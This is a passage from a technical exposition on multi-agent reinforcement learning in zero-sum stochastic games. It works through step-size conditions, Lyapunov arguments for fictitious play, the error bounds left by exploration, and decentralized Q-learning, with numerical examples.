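H(m) goes to zero as m does, and for small enough m the number in the brackets is below 1. The probabilities then have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, n ≤ mc happens only finitely often. Since τ was arbitrary, the ratio goes to zero.

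The argument needs the condition for only one m, which depends on p and therefore on the exploration rate and the number of actions. Sayin and colleagues assume the condition for every m, so their step sizes work for any finite game and any ε.

This guarantee is asymptotic, and for the rarest pairs the ratio becomes small only after hundreds of billions of visits. The ratio also overstates the disturbance from those pairs, because they occur so rarely. With β_n = 1/n, a pair that occurs in a fraction m of visits has an average step per visit of m · 1/(mc) = 1/c after c visits, the same as an entry that changes every time. After a million visits, a belief reflects about the last 1,150 visits. A given rare pair has about a 3 percent chance of occurring in that period, and its entry changes only when the pair occurs. The lemma bounds the size of every step, which is a stronger condition than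 necessary for the stage game to stay nearly constant while the beliefs adjust.

### A schedule that meets only the plain condition

The stronger condition does not follow from the plain one, as the following schedule shows. Divide the visits into blocks j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Block j has length (j+1)!, and within it

α = 1/j! and β = 1/(j+1)!.

The ratio β/α is 1/(j+1), which goes to zero. In each block, the α's add up to j+1 and the β's to 1, so both sums over all blocks are infinite. Their squares add up to (j+1)/j! and 1/(j+1)! in each block, so both sums of squares over all blocks are finite. The schedule therefore meets every requirement except possibly the one involving m.

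If the players choose a pair at half of their visits, m = ½. The first eight blocks contain 409,112 visits. When the state's counter enters block 9, α drops to 1/9!, or 1/362,880. The pair's counter is then at about 204,556, which is still in block 8, where β is also 1/362,880. The two step sizes stay equal until the state's counter reaches about 818,000. The same thing happens at the start of every later block, so the ratio keeps returning to 1 and doesn't converge to zero. For any other m below 1, the ratio also returns to 1 at the start of every sufficiently late block.

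During this stretch of block 9, the entry moves about 43 percent of the way to its target while the beliefs replace about 68 percent of their content, so the stage game is no longer close to constant. If the two counters had matched, β would have been ten times smaller and the entry would have moved about 5 percent of the way.

This proves only that the lemma doesn't apply, not that learning diverges under the schedule. After the stretch ends, more than three million visits remain in block 9, enough to replace the beliefs' old content many times over while the entry moves slowly. In later blocks, the quiet period grows relative to the disturbed one. The players may well converge anyway, but proving it would require a different argument.

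The problem comes from the sudden drops in β, which falls by a factor of j+1 between blocks. The stronger condition holds if one keeps these β's and replaces the α's by (c+1)^(−0.51). The β's are at most about 2/c, so β_⌊mc⌋ is at most about 2/(mc), and its ratio to α_c goes to zero. The bounded-multiple condition of Perkins and Leslie fails for these β's.

### What this means for fading exploration

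If the players explore less over time, the share of visits at which a rare pair occurs goes to zero. No fixed m then describes how far that pair's counter falls behind, so the condition above is no longer enough. A rough calculation suggests a replacement.

With exploration rate c^(−κ) for both players, a pair in which neither action is a best response has come up about c^(1−2κ) times after c visits, apart from a constant. Its step size is then about c^(−ρ_β(1−2κ)). Dividing by α_c gives c to the power ρ_α − ρ_β(1−2κ), which goes to zero only if

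ρ_β (1−2κ) > ρ_α.

For the exponents 0.51 and 1, this means κ < 0.245. Because ρ_α is above ½ and ρ_β is at most 1, κ must be below ¼ for any exponents in the usual range. The pairs keep recurring up to κ = ½, so in this calculation the speed of the updates limits κ more than the need for recurrence does.

Even when κ is below the limit, the ratio can fall very slowly. For κ = 0.2 and four actions per player, the ratio is about 9.6 · c^(−0.09), and the constant 9.6 keeps it above 1 for about 80 billion visits. For κ = 0.1, it drops below 1 after about 7,000 visits.

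This is a heuristic because it replaces a random count with its expected value and the lemma of Sayin and colleagues assumes a fixed ε. It may also be too strict. The pair's average step per visit stays near 1/c however quickly exploration fades, so a proof based on average movement might allow a larger κ. Ozdaglar and colleagues say only that the players can reach an exact equilibrium if exploration vanishes at a certain rate, and that technical details can limit the result in games where some states are reachable only through particular actions.

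Sayin, Zhang and colleagues instead remove the lag by dividing each step by the probability of the action taken, so that the estimates for all actions in a state move at the same speed on average.

### What the beliefs do while the values stand still

Once E is negligible, the remaining question is how beliefs behave in a fixed stage game. Let π¹ be player 2's belief about player 1, let π² be player 1's belief about player 2, and let Q¹ and Q² be the two players' tables for this state, which are now constant. Sayin and colleagues replace the many small random updates with a smooth motion in continuous time:

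dπⁱ/dt = (1−ε) aⁱ + ε uⁱ − πⁱ, for i = 1, 2.

Here aⁱ is a best response of player i in Qⁱ to the current belief about the other player, and uⁱ is the uniform distribution over player i's actions. One unit of time is the number of visits over which the α's add up to 1. The belief about each player moves toward that player's average behavior, which is mostly a best response and occasionally a random action. The random deviations from this average are the exploration noise ν, which averages out.

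When two actions tie, aⁱ can be either of them or any mixture. The right-hand side is then a set of possible velocities, so the formula is a differential inclusion rather than a differential equation. The result holds for any way of breaking ties.

One way to show where such a motion ends up is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until it reaches zero. Harris found one in 1998 for zero-sum games without exploration. It is h¹ + h², where h¹ and h² are the payoffs that players 1 and 2 expect from their best responses. In a zero-sum stage game, this equals the sum of what each player could gain by deviating if both played according to the beliefs, so it is zero exactly when the beliefs form an equilibrium of the stage game.

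In Open with q = 1, suppose player 2 wrongly expects Top and player 1 wrongly expects Left, each 90 percent of the time. Player 1 then expects 3.6 from Bottom and player 2 expects −2.2 from Left, so their expected payoffs sum to 1.4.

The sum falls because each belief moves toward the best response of the player it describes. As π² moves toward a², player 1's expected payoff h¹ changes at the rate

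a¹·Q¹a² − h¹,

where a¹·Q¹a² is what she would get if both played their current best responses. (She may also switch to another action along the way, but at the moment of switching both actions are equally good, so this adds nothing.) Similarly, h² changes at the rate a¹·Q²a² − h². Together,

d(h¹+h²)/dt = a¹·(Q¹+Q²)a² − (h¹+h²).

If the stage game is zero-sum, Q¹+Q² is zero and the sum decays like e^(−t). In the example, it falls from 1.4 to about 0.5 after one unit of time and to below 0.01 after five.

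The sum measures payoffs, so it can go to zero while the beliefs keep drifting among several equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that in certain zero-sum matrix games, fictitious play can't converge to a single equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state. The value of the future can add the same number to every entry, which leaves the best responses unchanged, so the same drift is possible for players who know the model and use α = 1/c. Sayin and colleagues state that the beliefs converge to some equilibrium, but their proof shows that the beliefs approach the set of equilibria, which is how the theorem should be read.

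### Stage games that are not zero-sum

Harris's argument requires Q¹+Q² to be zero, but during learning it usually isn't, because both players can overestimate the value of the same state. Suppose player 2's table for Open is the negative of player 1's, with 0.5 added to every entry. Then h¹+h² starts at 1.9 and falls toward 0.5 instead of 0. The beliefs have reached an equilibrium, but the players still expect payoffs that add up to more than the game can give them.

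Sayin and colleagues subtract the part of the sum that such a mismatch can explain. Their Lyapunov function is

V = max( h¹ + h² − λ‖Q¹+Q²‖, 0 ),

where ‖Q¹+Q²‖ is the largest entry of Q¹+Q² in absolute value and λ is a number slightly above 1. The term a¹·(Q¹+Q²)a² in the equation above is at most ‖Q¹+Q²‖. Whenever V is positive, h¹+h² is larger than λ‖Q¹+Q²‖, so its rate of change is negative and V falls. Once V reaches zero, it stays there.

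In the example, ‖Q¹+Q²‖ is 0.5. With λ = 1.1, V reaches zero when h¹+h² has fallen to 0.55, after about 3.3 units of time. With λ = 1, V would approach zero but never reach it, because h¹+h² only tends to 0.5.

V = 0 implies only that, in the limit, the players' value estimates for a state add up to at most λ times the largest mismatch in their Q-entries there. As Sayin and colleagues point out, it doesn't imply that the beliefs are an equilibrium of the stage game. But it does limit how large the mismatch can remain. When each player updates an entry, the payoffs r and −r cancel in the sum of the two tables, so the new sum moves toward γ times the sum of the two value estimates for the next state. That is at most about γλ times the largest old mismatch, so the mismatch shrinks if γλ is below 1. λ therefore has to be above 1 for the beliefs to settle and below 1/γ for the Q-tables to agree.

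Exploration adds another term. With ε > 0, the beliefs move partly toward the uniform distribution, and h¹+h² changes at the rate

(1−ε) a¹·(Q¹+Q²)a² + ε (a¹·Q¹u² + u¹·Q²a²) − (h¹+h²).

The middle part doesn't cancel even in a zero-sum stage game. Sayin and colleagues therefore replace ‖Q¹+Q²‖ in V by

ζ = (1−ε)‖Q¹+Q²‖ + ε‖Q¹‖ + ε‖Q²‖.

They also require λ(1−ε) < 1. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, λ must be below about 1.02, whereas without exploration it could be up to 1.25. If payoffs are between −1 and 1, the Q-table entries are at most 5 in absolute value in the limit, so the extra terms in ζ add up to at most 0.2. The sum of the value estimates may therefore stay about 0.2 above zero, even if the two Q-tables are exact negatives of each other.

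### Comparable speeds

If the value estimates always changed at a fixed fraction b of the beliefs' speed, the belief updates would still shrink the gap h¹+h² at a rate proportional to its size, but changes in the stage game could widen it at a rate proportional to b. The two effects balance when the gap is of order b.

Baudin and Laraki prove results of this kind for two learning rules. The first, in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games* (2021), is for players who know the model. Each player keeps one value per state, as in the procedure with counted transitions. In the basic version, the values and the frequencies both have steps of order 1/n. For the continuous-time form of this rule in zero-sum games, they show that the frequencies approach the set of strategies from which neither player can gain more than A·b, where A depends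 only on the payoffs and the discount factor. If b goes to zero, the limit is an exact equilibrium. Leslie, Perkins and Xu had studied this two-timescale case in 2020.

In the version for unknown transitions, Baudin and Laraki update the values with steps b/(n+1). They prove that the recorded frequencies converge with probability 1 to the set of approximate equilibria of the game with the small bonus for randomizing. The error is at most D·b, where D is again a constant of the game. The game must satisfy the strong condition that every sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other.

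The proof follows the gap w between what the two players could secure by deviating. With C a constant, f the smallest share of time the game spends in any state and η a lower bound on how often the players try each joint action, they show

dw/dt ≤ −f·w + C·b + C·e^(−ηft).

The first term comes from the beliefs adapting, which happens more slowly for rarely visited states. The second comes from the movement of the values. The third comes from errors in the estimated model and goes to zero. So, in the limit, w is at most 2Cb/f.

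Tracking the constants through the proof gives a bound of 192·C·b/((1−γ)f) on the equilibrium error in the stage games. For γ = 0.8 and three equally visited states, this is 2,880·C·b. Baudin and Laraki scale payoffs by 1−γ, so with payoffs between −1 and 1 a player can never gain more than about 2 by deviating. If C is 1, the bound is therefore informative only for b below about 1/1,400, which excludes b = 1, where the two speeds are equal. The players may do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

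To remove the error, Baudin and Laraki have the players halve b repeatedly. When the model is known, the players do this after a number of stages that they can compute from b. For unknown transitions, Baudin and Laraki suggest that the players halve b whenever w falls below a threshold. In either case, b goes to zero in steps, so an exact equilibrium again requires the values to change arbitrarily slowly relative to the beliefs, while a fixed b is enough only for an approximate equilibrium.

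Their players also avoid the mismatch that Sayin and colleagues handle with λ. They value a state at the average payoff under both players' recorded frequencies, a variant that Sayin and colleagues set aside as unnatural. Because the two players' initial values differ only in sign, every stage game stays zero-sum.

The assumption of equal starting values is probably only a convenience. If the two players' values for the states don't initially sum to zero, each update moves the sum for a state toward γ times an average of the sums for the possible next states, so the largest sum shrinks. With b = 1 and γ = 0.8, it shrinks roughly like n^(−0.2), and about 6 percent of it remains after a million stages. Sayin and colleagues can't use this argument because a best response is a maximum, and two maxima can have a positive sum even when the underlying tables are exact opposites. Baudin and Laraki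 prove convergence from different starting values only for team games, where the players' payoffs differ by at most a constant.

When the players have identical interests, value and strategy estimates can change at comparable speeds. Baudin and Laraki show that, with a known model, the frequencies converge to exact equilibria even at b = 1, because every best response raises the payoff that both players are trying to increase. The 2021 paper by Sayin and colleagues left open whether their rule converges in such games, since the players' separate best-response values need not stay identical.

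Other researchers have the two players learn at different speeds, instead of updating the two tables at different speeds. Baudin and Laraki cite 2020 work by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich in which each player improves their strategy by small gradient steps, and the convergence guarantee fails if both use the same speed. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues object that the players would need some implicit coordination to decide which of them learns faster. If both players instead update values slowly and beliefs quickly, they can use the same step sizes.

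## Convergence of the value estimates and the error that exploration leaves

The beliefs adapt while the Q-tables barely change, so the remaining question is where the Q-tables end up. Each correction to a Q-entry consists of a step toward Shapley's target, a sampling error with mean zero, and a tracking error. The tracking error may not vanish if exploration stays constant. Sayin and colleagues handle all of this with one theorem, which they apply twice.

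### A contraction with a persistent error

Take a list y of numbers, one for each state and joint action, and let ‖y‖ be the largest of them in absolute value. Suppose every update of an entry has the form

y(s,a) ← (1−β) · y(s,a) + β · (g + e + ω).

Here g is some number between −γ‖y‖ and γ‖y‖. The error e may persist, but its limsup is at most c. (The limsup of a sequence is the lowest level that it eventually stays below, up to an arbitrarily small margin.) The noise ω has mean zero given the past and bounded variance. Suppose also that y stays bounded, and that each entry's step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Then, with probability 1,

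limsup ‖y‖ ≤ c/(1−γ).

The noise does not affect the limit, but a persistent error of c in the targets can leave an error of up to 5c when γ = 0.8. An error of c in one entry can change the targets that depend on it by up to γc, which can change other targets by up to γ²c, and so on. The bound cannot be improved in general, because an entry with value y whose target is always 0.8y + c converges to exactly 5c, whereas it would converge to 0 without the error.

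Tsitsiklis proved the case c = 0, which required a new kind of proof. The classical proofs show that a smooth measure of distance, such as the sum of squared errors, shrinks on average. Q-learning only shrinks the largest error. For example, if two entries have errors of 1 and 0, the target for the correct entry can be off by 0.8. Updating that entry raises the sum of squares, while the largest error stays at 1. The other standard method, which approximates the updates by a differential equation, would have required every state-action pair to occur with a well-defined long-run frequency.

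Tsitsiklis adapted a method from the theory of parallel computation, where processors update different numbers at different times and may work with outdated values. In his theorem, the choice of which entry to update can depend on the entire history, as long as it does not depend on future noise. Learning in a game requires this because the players' tables determine which joint action they play next.

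### How the bounds shrink

Take γ = 0.8 and c = 0.16, so that the theorem promises a limit of 0.8. Suppose that from some stage on, no entry exceeds 0.8 + T in size, with T = 10. Apart from the noise, a target is then at most

0.8 · (0.8 + T) + 0.16 = 0.8 + 0.8·T.

The 0.8 stays the same, and only the excess T shrinks. The proof adds a small margin, say 0.05·T, because e may still be slightly above c. The bound on the entries was 10.8, and the new bound on the targets is 9.3.

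The entries need time to follow their targets, so the proof bounds each entry using two auxiliary sequences with the entry's own step sizes. Y starts at 10.8 and moves toward 9.3 without noise. W starts at 0 and accumulates only the noise, as in the earlier 70 percent example. By induction, the entry always lies between −Y + W and Y + W. Y approaches 9.3 because the steps add up to infinity, and W goes to zero because their squares have a finite sum. So after some finite, random time, no entry exceeds 9.8, which is 0.8 + 0.9·T.

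The same argument then applies again with T = 9 and a new W. The bound is about 4.3 after ten rounds, 2.0 after twenty and 0.9 after forty-four, and it tends to 0.8.

A round lasts until the slowest entry has moved far enough, so its length depends on the rarest joint actions. With step sizes 1/n and half of the margin reserved for W, each round requires about six times as many visits to an entry as the one before. Forty-four rounds would multiply the visits by about 10³⁴. This factor comes from loose bounds in the proof rather than the behavior of the players, so the proof gives no realistic estimate of how fast they learn.

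### First the sum of the tables, then each table

Sayin and colleagues first apply the theorem to the sum Q̄ = Q̂¹ + Q̂² of the two players' tables. Both players see the same joint action and next state and use the same step size. Adding their updates gives

Q̄(s,a) ← (1−β) · Q̄(s,a) + β · γ · v̄(s'),

where v̄ = v̂¹ + v̂² is the sum of their value estimates. The payoffs cancel. So does much of the sampling error, because the same next state that surprises one player favorably surprises the other unfavorably. In the 70 percent example, if player 2's values are the exact negatives of player 1's, the two sampling errors cancel completely.

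To use the theorem, one has to bound v̄ by the size of Q̄. From below, v̄ is at least −‖Q̄‖, because each player's best response earns at least as much as playing the way the opponent expects. From above, the Lyapunov function gives, for large k,

v̄ ≤ ‖Q̄‖ + λεD,

up to a term that goes to zero. D is now the sum of both players' limits on the size of a Q-entry. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.8, each limit is 5 and D is 10. (Earlier sections used D for one player's limit.)

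The theorem therefore applies with c = γλεD, and

limsup ‖Q̄‖ ≤ γλεD/(1−γ) < εD/(1−γ).

The last step uses λ < 1/γ. For ε = 0.02, the result is 1. Since λ only has to exceed 1, one could choose it close to 1, which makes c about 0.16 and the limit about 0.8.

This also limits the tracking error, by the following comparison. Player 1's estimate v̂¹ is at least the minimax value of her table. That minimax value is at least what she would secure by playing the way player 2 expects her to, which is at least −v̂² − ‖Q̄‖. Hence

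0 ≤ v̂¹ − val[Q̂¹] ≤ v̄ + ‖Q̄‖.

Both terms on the right are small in the limit, so v̂¹ stays close to the minimax value that Shapley's method would use.

The second application takes y = Q̂¹ − Q*, where Q* is the equilibrium table. The Shapley operator leaves Q* unchanged and shrinks distances by γ, so each target differs from the corresponding entry of Q* by at most γ‖y‖ plus the tracking error and the noise. With ε = 0.02, the tracking error contributes at most 1.8, so Q̂¹ ends up within 1.8/(1 − γ) = 1.8/0.2 = 9 of Q*.

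Players who know the model do not explore, so c is zero both times and the Q-tables converge exactly to the equilibrium tables. Sayin and colleagues also apply the theorem to games with a known model and payoffs that almost sum to zero. If the sum of the two players' payoffs never exceeds d in absolute value, the limiting error in the Q-entries is at most d(1+γ)/(γ(1−γ)²). For γ = 0.8 and d = 0.01, this is about 0.56.

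### The theorem for model-free players

Suppose both players follow the model-free rule with the same constant ε, the game visits every state infinitely often, and the step sizes meet the conditions of the previous two sections. Sayin and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every Q-entry satisfies

limsup |Q̂(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ εD · (1+γ)/(1−γ)²,

and the Nash gap of the pair of beliefs satisfies

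limsup (Nash gap) ≤ 2εD · (1+γ)²/(γ(1−γ)³).

Sampling the transitions adds no error in the limit, however large the variance of the samples. The remaining error is linear in ε and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

A simple game shows where this error comes from. It has one state, and each player has one sound action and three blunders. If exactly one player blunders, that player loses 1 to the other, and otherwise both get 0. In equilibrium both choose the sound action, and the game is worth 0. With ε = 0.02, each player blunders in 1.5 percent of stages, so player 1 learns to expect a gain of 0.015 per stage. Her value estimate leaves out her own blunders because it assumes that she will always play her best response. With γ = 0.8, it settles at 0.015/0.2 = 0.075. Player 2's estimate of his own value settles at 0.075 for the same reason, although the two values should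 sum to 0.

This table compares the guaranteed limits with what happens in the game of blunders. The guarantees are for ε = 0.02, γ = 0.8 and payoffs between −1 and 1.

| Quantity | Guaranteed limit | Value | Game of blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the players' Q-entries | εD/(1−γ) | 1 | 0.12 |
| Sum of their value estimates | εD(1/(1−γ) + 1/γ) | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Value estimate minus minimax value of own table | εD(2/(1−γ) + 1/γ) | 2.25 | 0.015 |
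| Error of a Q-entry | εD(1+γ)/(1−γ)² | 9 | 0.06 |
| Error of a value estimate | εD(1+γ)/(γ(1−γ)²) | 11.25 | 0.075 |
| Best-response payoff against the belief, minus equilibrium value | εD(1+γ)²/(γ(1−γ)³) | 101.25 | 0.075 |
| Nash gap | twice the previous row | 202.5 | 0.075 |

In the long run, none of these quantities can exceed 10, because all discounted payoffs lie between −5 and 5. The bound of 9 on the Q-entries is therefore only slightly tighter than this limit, and the bound of about 202 on the Nash gap adds no information.

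The bound on the gap becomes informative when ε is below about 0.001, and it equals about 1 when ε is 0.0001. But with four actions per player and ε = 0.0001, a particular joint action in which neither player takes a best response occurs about once in 1.6 billion visits to the state. For γ = 0.99, the largest possible gap is 200, and the bound is smaller than that only when ε is below about 1 in 8 million.

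### Why the bound on the gap is so large

Each row of the table takes the worst case of the rows above it. The largest increase comes near the end, where the proof uses the equilibrium table to bound the gap. The proof adds the possible error of a Q-entry (9) to that of a value estimate (11.25), divides the sum by 1−γ, and doubles the result.

If the value estimates converge, a shorter argument bounds the error, though the theorem does not establish that they converge for a constant ε. Each Q-entry then converges to the payoff plus γ times the average value estimate of the next state, and each value estimate is the best-response payoff in the Q-table. These equations define the most a player can earn against an opponent who keeps playing according to her belief. So v̂¹ is the most player 1 can earn against player 2's recorded play, and v̂² is the most player 2 can earn against player 1's.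 Since the payoffs sum to zero, neither player can gain more than v̂¹ + v̂² by deviating from the pair of beliefs. This sum is at most 1.25 by the table, and at most 1 if λ is close to 1. The bound of 202 is therefore probably far too pessimistic about the learning rule itself.

Exploration often causes no lasting bias. In the state Open with q = 1, for example, player 1's equilibrium strategy is Top with probability two thirds. With ε = 0.02, random moves alone give each action a probability of only 0.01, and she can compensate for them. If Top is her best response in 67.0 percent of visits instead of 66.7, she plays it exactly two thirds of the time overall. Player 2 can do the same, so the correct tables with the equilibrium beliefs are a resting point of the learning rule. The same holds in any game with an equilibrium in which each player gives each of her m actions more than probability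 ε/m in every state. The bias appears when equilibrium requires a player to avoid some action almost completely, as in the game of blunders.

### Treating the random actions as part of the game

Donmez and colleagues bound the effect of exploration in a different way. Their players do not see each other's actions. Each stores a mixed strategy μ, follows it with probability 1−ε, and otherwise takes a uniformly random action. The strategy they actually play is therefore

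π = (1−ε) · μ + ε · (uniform).

One can describe the same behavior as play without exploration in a slightly different game. Suppose that players only choose an intended action, and that the rules of the game replace it with a random one with probability ε. In Open, with q = 1 and ε = 0.02, the intended joint action Top and Left becomes

- Top and Left with probability 0.9801,
- Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, with probability 0.0099 each,
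- Bottom and Right with probability 0.0001.

When the players intend Top and Left, the expected payoff is therefore 0.0198 instead of 0, and the game moves to Open with probability 0.9801, to Won with 0.0198 and to Lost with 0.0001. The same calculation for every joint action gives the payoffs and transition probabilities of what Donmez and colleagues call the effective game. It is an ordinary zero-sum stochastic game, with a value and optimal stationary strategies. Playing μ in it produces the same payoffs as playing π in the original game.

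According to their theorem, the Nash gap of μ in the effective game goes to zero with probability 1, so exploration leaves no error in that game. Exploration matters only when one evaluates π in the original game, against opponents or deviations that do not explore.

Suppose μ is an exact equilibrium of the effective game. Then player 1 cannot improve on her part of π by switching to any other strategy that contains the same amount of random play. What she could still gain is the benefit of dropping the random moves. Let R be the largest absolute payoff. Replacing a fraction ε of her moves changes her expected payoff in the current stage by at most 2εR. It changes the expected value of the next state by at most 2εR/(1−γ), which counts γ times. Together this is 2εR/(1−γ) per stage. The loss can recur at every stage, so the total is at most

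2εR/(1−γ)².

For γ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss per stage is at most 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, so the Nash gap is at most 1. The argument does not use the zero-sum property and works for any number of players.

This bound is close to the best possible. Suppose player 2 has only one action and player 1 has four. In a good state, one of player 1's actions pays 1 and keeps her there. The other three pay −1 and lead to a bad state, which pays −1 per stage and which she leaves only very rarely. Without exploration, the good state is worth 5. With ε = 0.02, exploration makes her play one of the three bad actions in 1.5 percent of stages in the good state, which lowers its value to about 4.29, so her gap is about 0.71. No guarantee that holds for all such games could be much below 1.

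For γ = 0.99, the bound of Donmez and colleagues becomes informative at ε = 0.01, and that of Sayin and colleagues at about ε = 1/8,000,000. As γ approaches 1, the first bound grows like 1/(1−γ)² and the second like 1/(1−γ)⁴, counting the factor 1/(1−γ) inside D.

### Where the difference comes from

One reason for the difference is how the players value a state. In the fictitious play of Sayin and colleagues, each player uses her best-response payoff, which ignores her own future exploration but includes her opponent's. The players therefore evaluate different games, and their estimates need not sum to zero when ε is positive. In the proof, the largest possible mismatch gives the persistent error c. The proof carries c through the theorem twice, and then through the bounds on the value estimates and the gap.

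In the rule of Donmez and colleagues, each player uses the average payoff of the strategy she actually plays, including its random moves. Both players then evaluate the same effective game, so any mismatch disappears over time, as it does for Baudin and Laraki's players, and c is zero. In the game of blunders, both players would correctly value the state at 0. The objection that such a player needs beliefs about her own behavior is weaker here, since these players store their own strategies anyway.

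Donmez and colleagues only sketch the proof for zero-sum games and refer to earlier work for the details. One equation in the sketch omits the payoff from stages in which both players explore at once, a term of order ε². Including this term simplifies the argument, because each entry of the effective game's stage games is then an exact average of entries of the original stage games. Averaging cannot increase distances, so the contraction by γ carries over.

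The two bounds also concern different strategies. The bound of 202 applies to the beliefs, which are weighted averages of past play. At any single stage, the players in Sayin and colleagues' model take a best response with probability 1−ε, so their current behavior can be far from equilibrium even when the beliefs are close to it. In Open, player 1 chooses Top with probability either 0.99 or 0.01. An opponent who knew her tables could predict nearly every move and keep her payoff far below the value of the game.

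The bound of 1 applies to π, the strategies that players use at the current stage in the work of Donmez and colleagues. These strategies change gradually toward a best response, so they can stay mixed. In the long run, an opponent would gain little from knowing such a player's tables, because her current strategy is itself close to optimal.

### Letting the error fade

Both bounds are proportional to ε, so it seems natural to reduce exploration toward zero over time. Sayin and colleagues remark that this can lead to an exact equilibrium, citing Leslie and Collins (2004), *Generalised weakened fictitious play*.

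Leslie and Collins study a version of fictitious play in a repeated matrix game, where each player's response may fall short of the best one by an amount that goes to zero. They show that in two-player zero-sum games the players' beliefs still approach the set of equilibria, however slowly the shortfall disappears. Fading exploration fits this description because a player who takes a random action with probability ε loses at most ε times the range of the payoffs in that stage, and this bound goes to zero with ε.

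They also allow the payoff matrix to change, as long as it converges. This is close to what happens in one state of a stochastic game, where the stage game converges if the Q-table does. But whether the Q-table converges depends on the beliefs, so the result for one state does not by itself establish convergence for the whole game.

In the part of their paper that Sayin and colleagues point to, players learn only from their own payoffs and have to keep trying every action, so the exploration rate does matter. The players use softmax with a temperature that falls slowly enough to keep each action's probability above a constant times n^(−ρ) after n rounds. The exponent ρ must be smaller than the difference between the exponents of the step sizes for strategies and for payoff estimates. Otherwise, the opponents' strategies could change too much between two trials of a rare action, and its payoff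 estimate would be out of date.

In their example these exponents are 1 and 0.6, and ρ is 0.1. With two actions, the smooth response then gives the worse-looking one a probability of 1/(1 + n^0.1). After the ten million rounds they simulate, this probability is still about 17 percent, and it would take about 10²⁰ rounds to fall to 1 percent. Exploration can therefore remain substantial throughout any actual run, even though it fades in theory.

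Most of a proof for the ε rule in stochastic games seems to be in place. If ε goes to zero, so does the persistent error in both applications of the convergence theorem, and the limit c/(1−γ) becomes 0. Leslie and Collins's result suggests how to treat the beliefs while ε decreases. The missing step is to show that the Q-table moves slowly compared with the beliefs, which Sayin and colleagues prove only for constant ε. The rough calculation in the previous section suggested that exploration at rate c^(−κ), where c now counts the visits to a state, would be safe for κ below ¼.

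Sayin, Zhang and colleagues proved for a related rule that payoff-based learners reach the exact equilibrium values when their softmax temperature goes to zero slowly enough.

Even if the calculation for the ε rule is right, the error would fade slowly. With κ = 0.2, the exploration rate reaches 0.02 after about 310 million visits to a state, and 0.0001 after 10²⁰. The players could instead keep ε constant for long periods and halve it between periods, as Baudin and Laraki do with the relative speed of the value updates. But they would need to know how long each period must last, and a theorem about the limit does not give that length.

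## Learning without seeing the opponent's actions

A payoff-based learner cannot keep a Q-table over joint actions because she does not see player 2's actions. She can still learn how well each of her own actions does on average against player 2's current strategy.

### The local Q-function

Let π²(j|s) be the probability that player 2 currently plays j in state s. The local Q-function of player 1 is

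L(s,i) = Σⱼ π²(j|s) Q(s,i,j),

with one entry per state and own action. In a game with 1,000 states and ten actions per player, this makes 10,000 numbers, against 100,000 for the full Q-table. The best response in s is the action with the largest entry, so a player who knew L would need neither Q nor π². A player who uses fictitious play calculates the same row totals from her beliefs and her Q-table.

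The drawback is that player 1 can't tell from her payoffs why an entry of L has changed. If the entry for Top in Open falls, player 2 may be playing Left more often, or staying in Open may have become worth less.

She samples L as before, by adding the payoff to the discounted value of the next state. But the sample now depends on two random draws. Take Open with γ = 3/4 and q = ½, and suppose that she values Open at 2.8 and that player 2 plays Left with probability 0.4. If she plays Top, her target is one of three numbers:

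| Player 2's action | Next state | Probability | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Won | 0.6 | 4 |
| Left | Open | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Left | Lost | 0.2 | 0 |

The average is 2.82 and the variance is 2.53. Player 2's choice of column accounts for 2.09 of the variance, and the random transition after Left accounts for the other 0.44. A player who sees the column has to average out only the transition noise.

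The errors are still martingale differences, because player 2's tables fix his probabilities before he draws his action. However, the average player 1 is estimating changes whenever player 2 changes his strategy.

In return, she needs much less exploration. For L she only has to repeat each of her own actions, whatever player 2 does, so the one-player results on exploration apply. The floor is of order ε instead of ε², and exploration may fade like c^(−κ) with κ up to 1 instead of ½. Columns that player 2 rarely plays don't cause trouble either, because they have little weight in L.

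### Decentralized Q-learning, step by step

Decentralized Q-learning, introduced by Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, extends individual Q-learning, a rule for repeated matrix games that Leslie and Collins published in 2005. Each player stores her estimates L̂(s,i) of the local Q-function, a value estimate v̂(s) for each state, and a count c of her visits to each state. She must also know a bound R on the size of the payoffs. She starts all estimates between −D and D, where D = R/(1−γ).

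At a visit to s she does the following.

1. She turns the entries L̂(s,·) into softmax probabilities π(i) at temperature τ_c and draws her action i from them.
2. She moves her value estimate toward the average of the entries under her own strategy: v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + β_c · [ Σ_b π(b) L̂(s,b) − v̂(s) ].
3. She receives r, sees the next state s', and corrects the entry for the action she took: L̂(s,i) ← L̂(s,i) + min{1, α_c/π(i)} · [ r + γ v̂(s') − L̂(s,i) ].

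As in fictitious play, the target in step 3 uses the value estimates from before the current stage.

Suppose her entries in Open are 2.8 for Top and 1.6 for Bottom, v̂(Open) is 2.4 and the temperature is 1. She plays Top with probability 0.77 and Bottom with probability 0.23. The average of the entries, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.52, so with β = 0.02 her value estimate rises from 2.4 to 2.402. Suppose she draws Bottom, receives 1 and reaches Won, which she correctly values at 4. The target is 1 + ¾·4 = 4. With α = 0.1 the step size is 0.1/0.23 = 0.43, and the entry for Bottom rises from 1.6 to 2.64. If she had drawn Top, the step size would have been 0.1/0.77 = 0.13.

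The slow table is now v̂. In fictitious play the Q-table changes slowly, and the player calculates v̂ from it whenever she needs it. A payoff-based learner has no such table, but a stage game is still there in the background, with entries

Q̂(s,i,j) = r(s,i,j) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,i,j) v̂(s').

Neither player can compute this matrix. But it changes only when v̂ does, so updating v̂ slowly keeps the matrix nearly constant while L̂ adapts to player 2's strategy.

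Some earlier decentralized methods kept the environment stable in a different way. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a form of Q-learning by Arslan and Yüksel in which all players hold their strategies fixed through long exploration phases, so each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process during each phase. The players must agree on when phases begin and end. The method also searches only for equilibria without randomization, which many zero-sum games don't have.

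### Why she divides by the probability of her action

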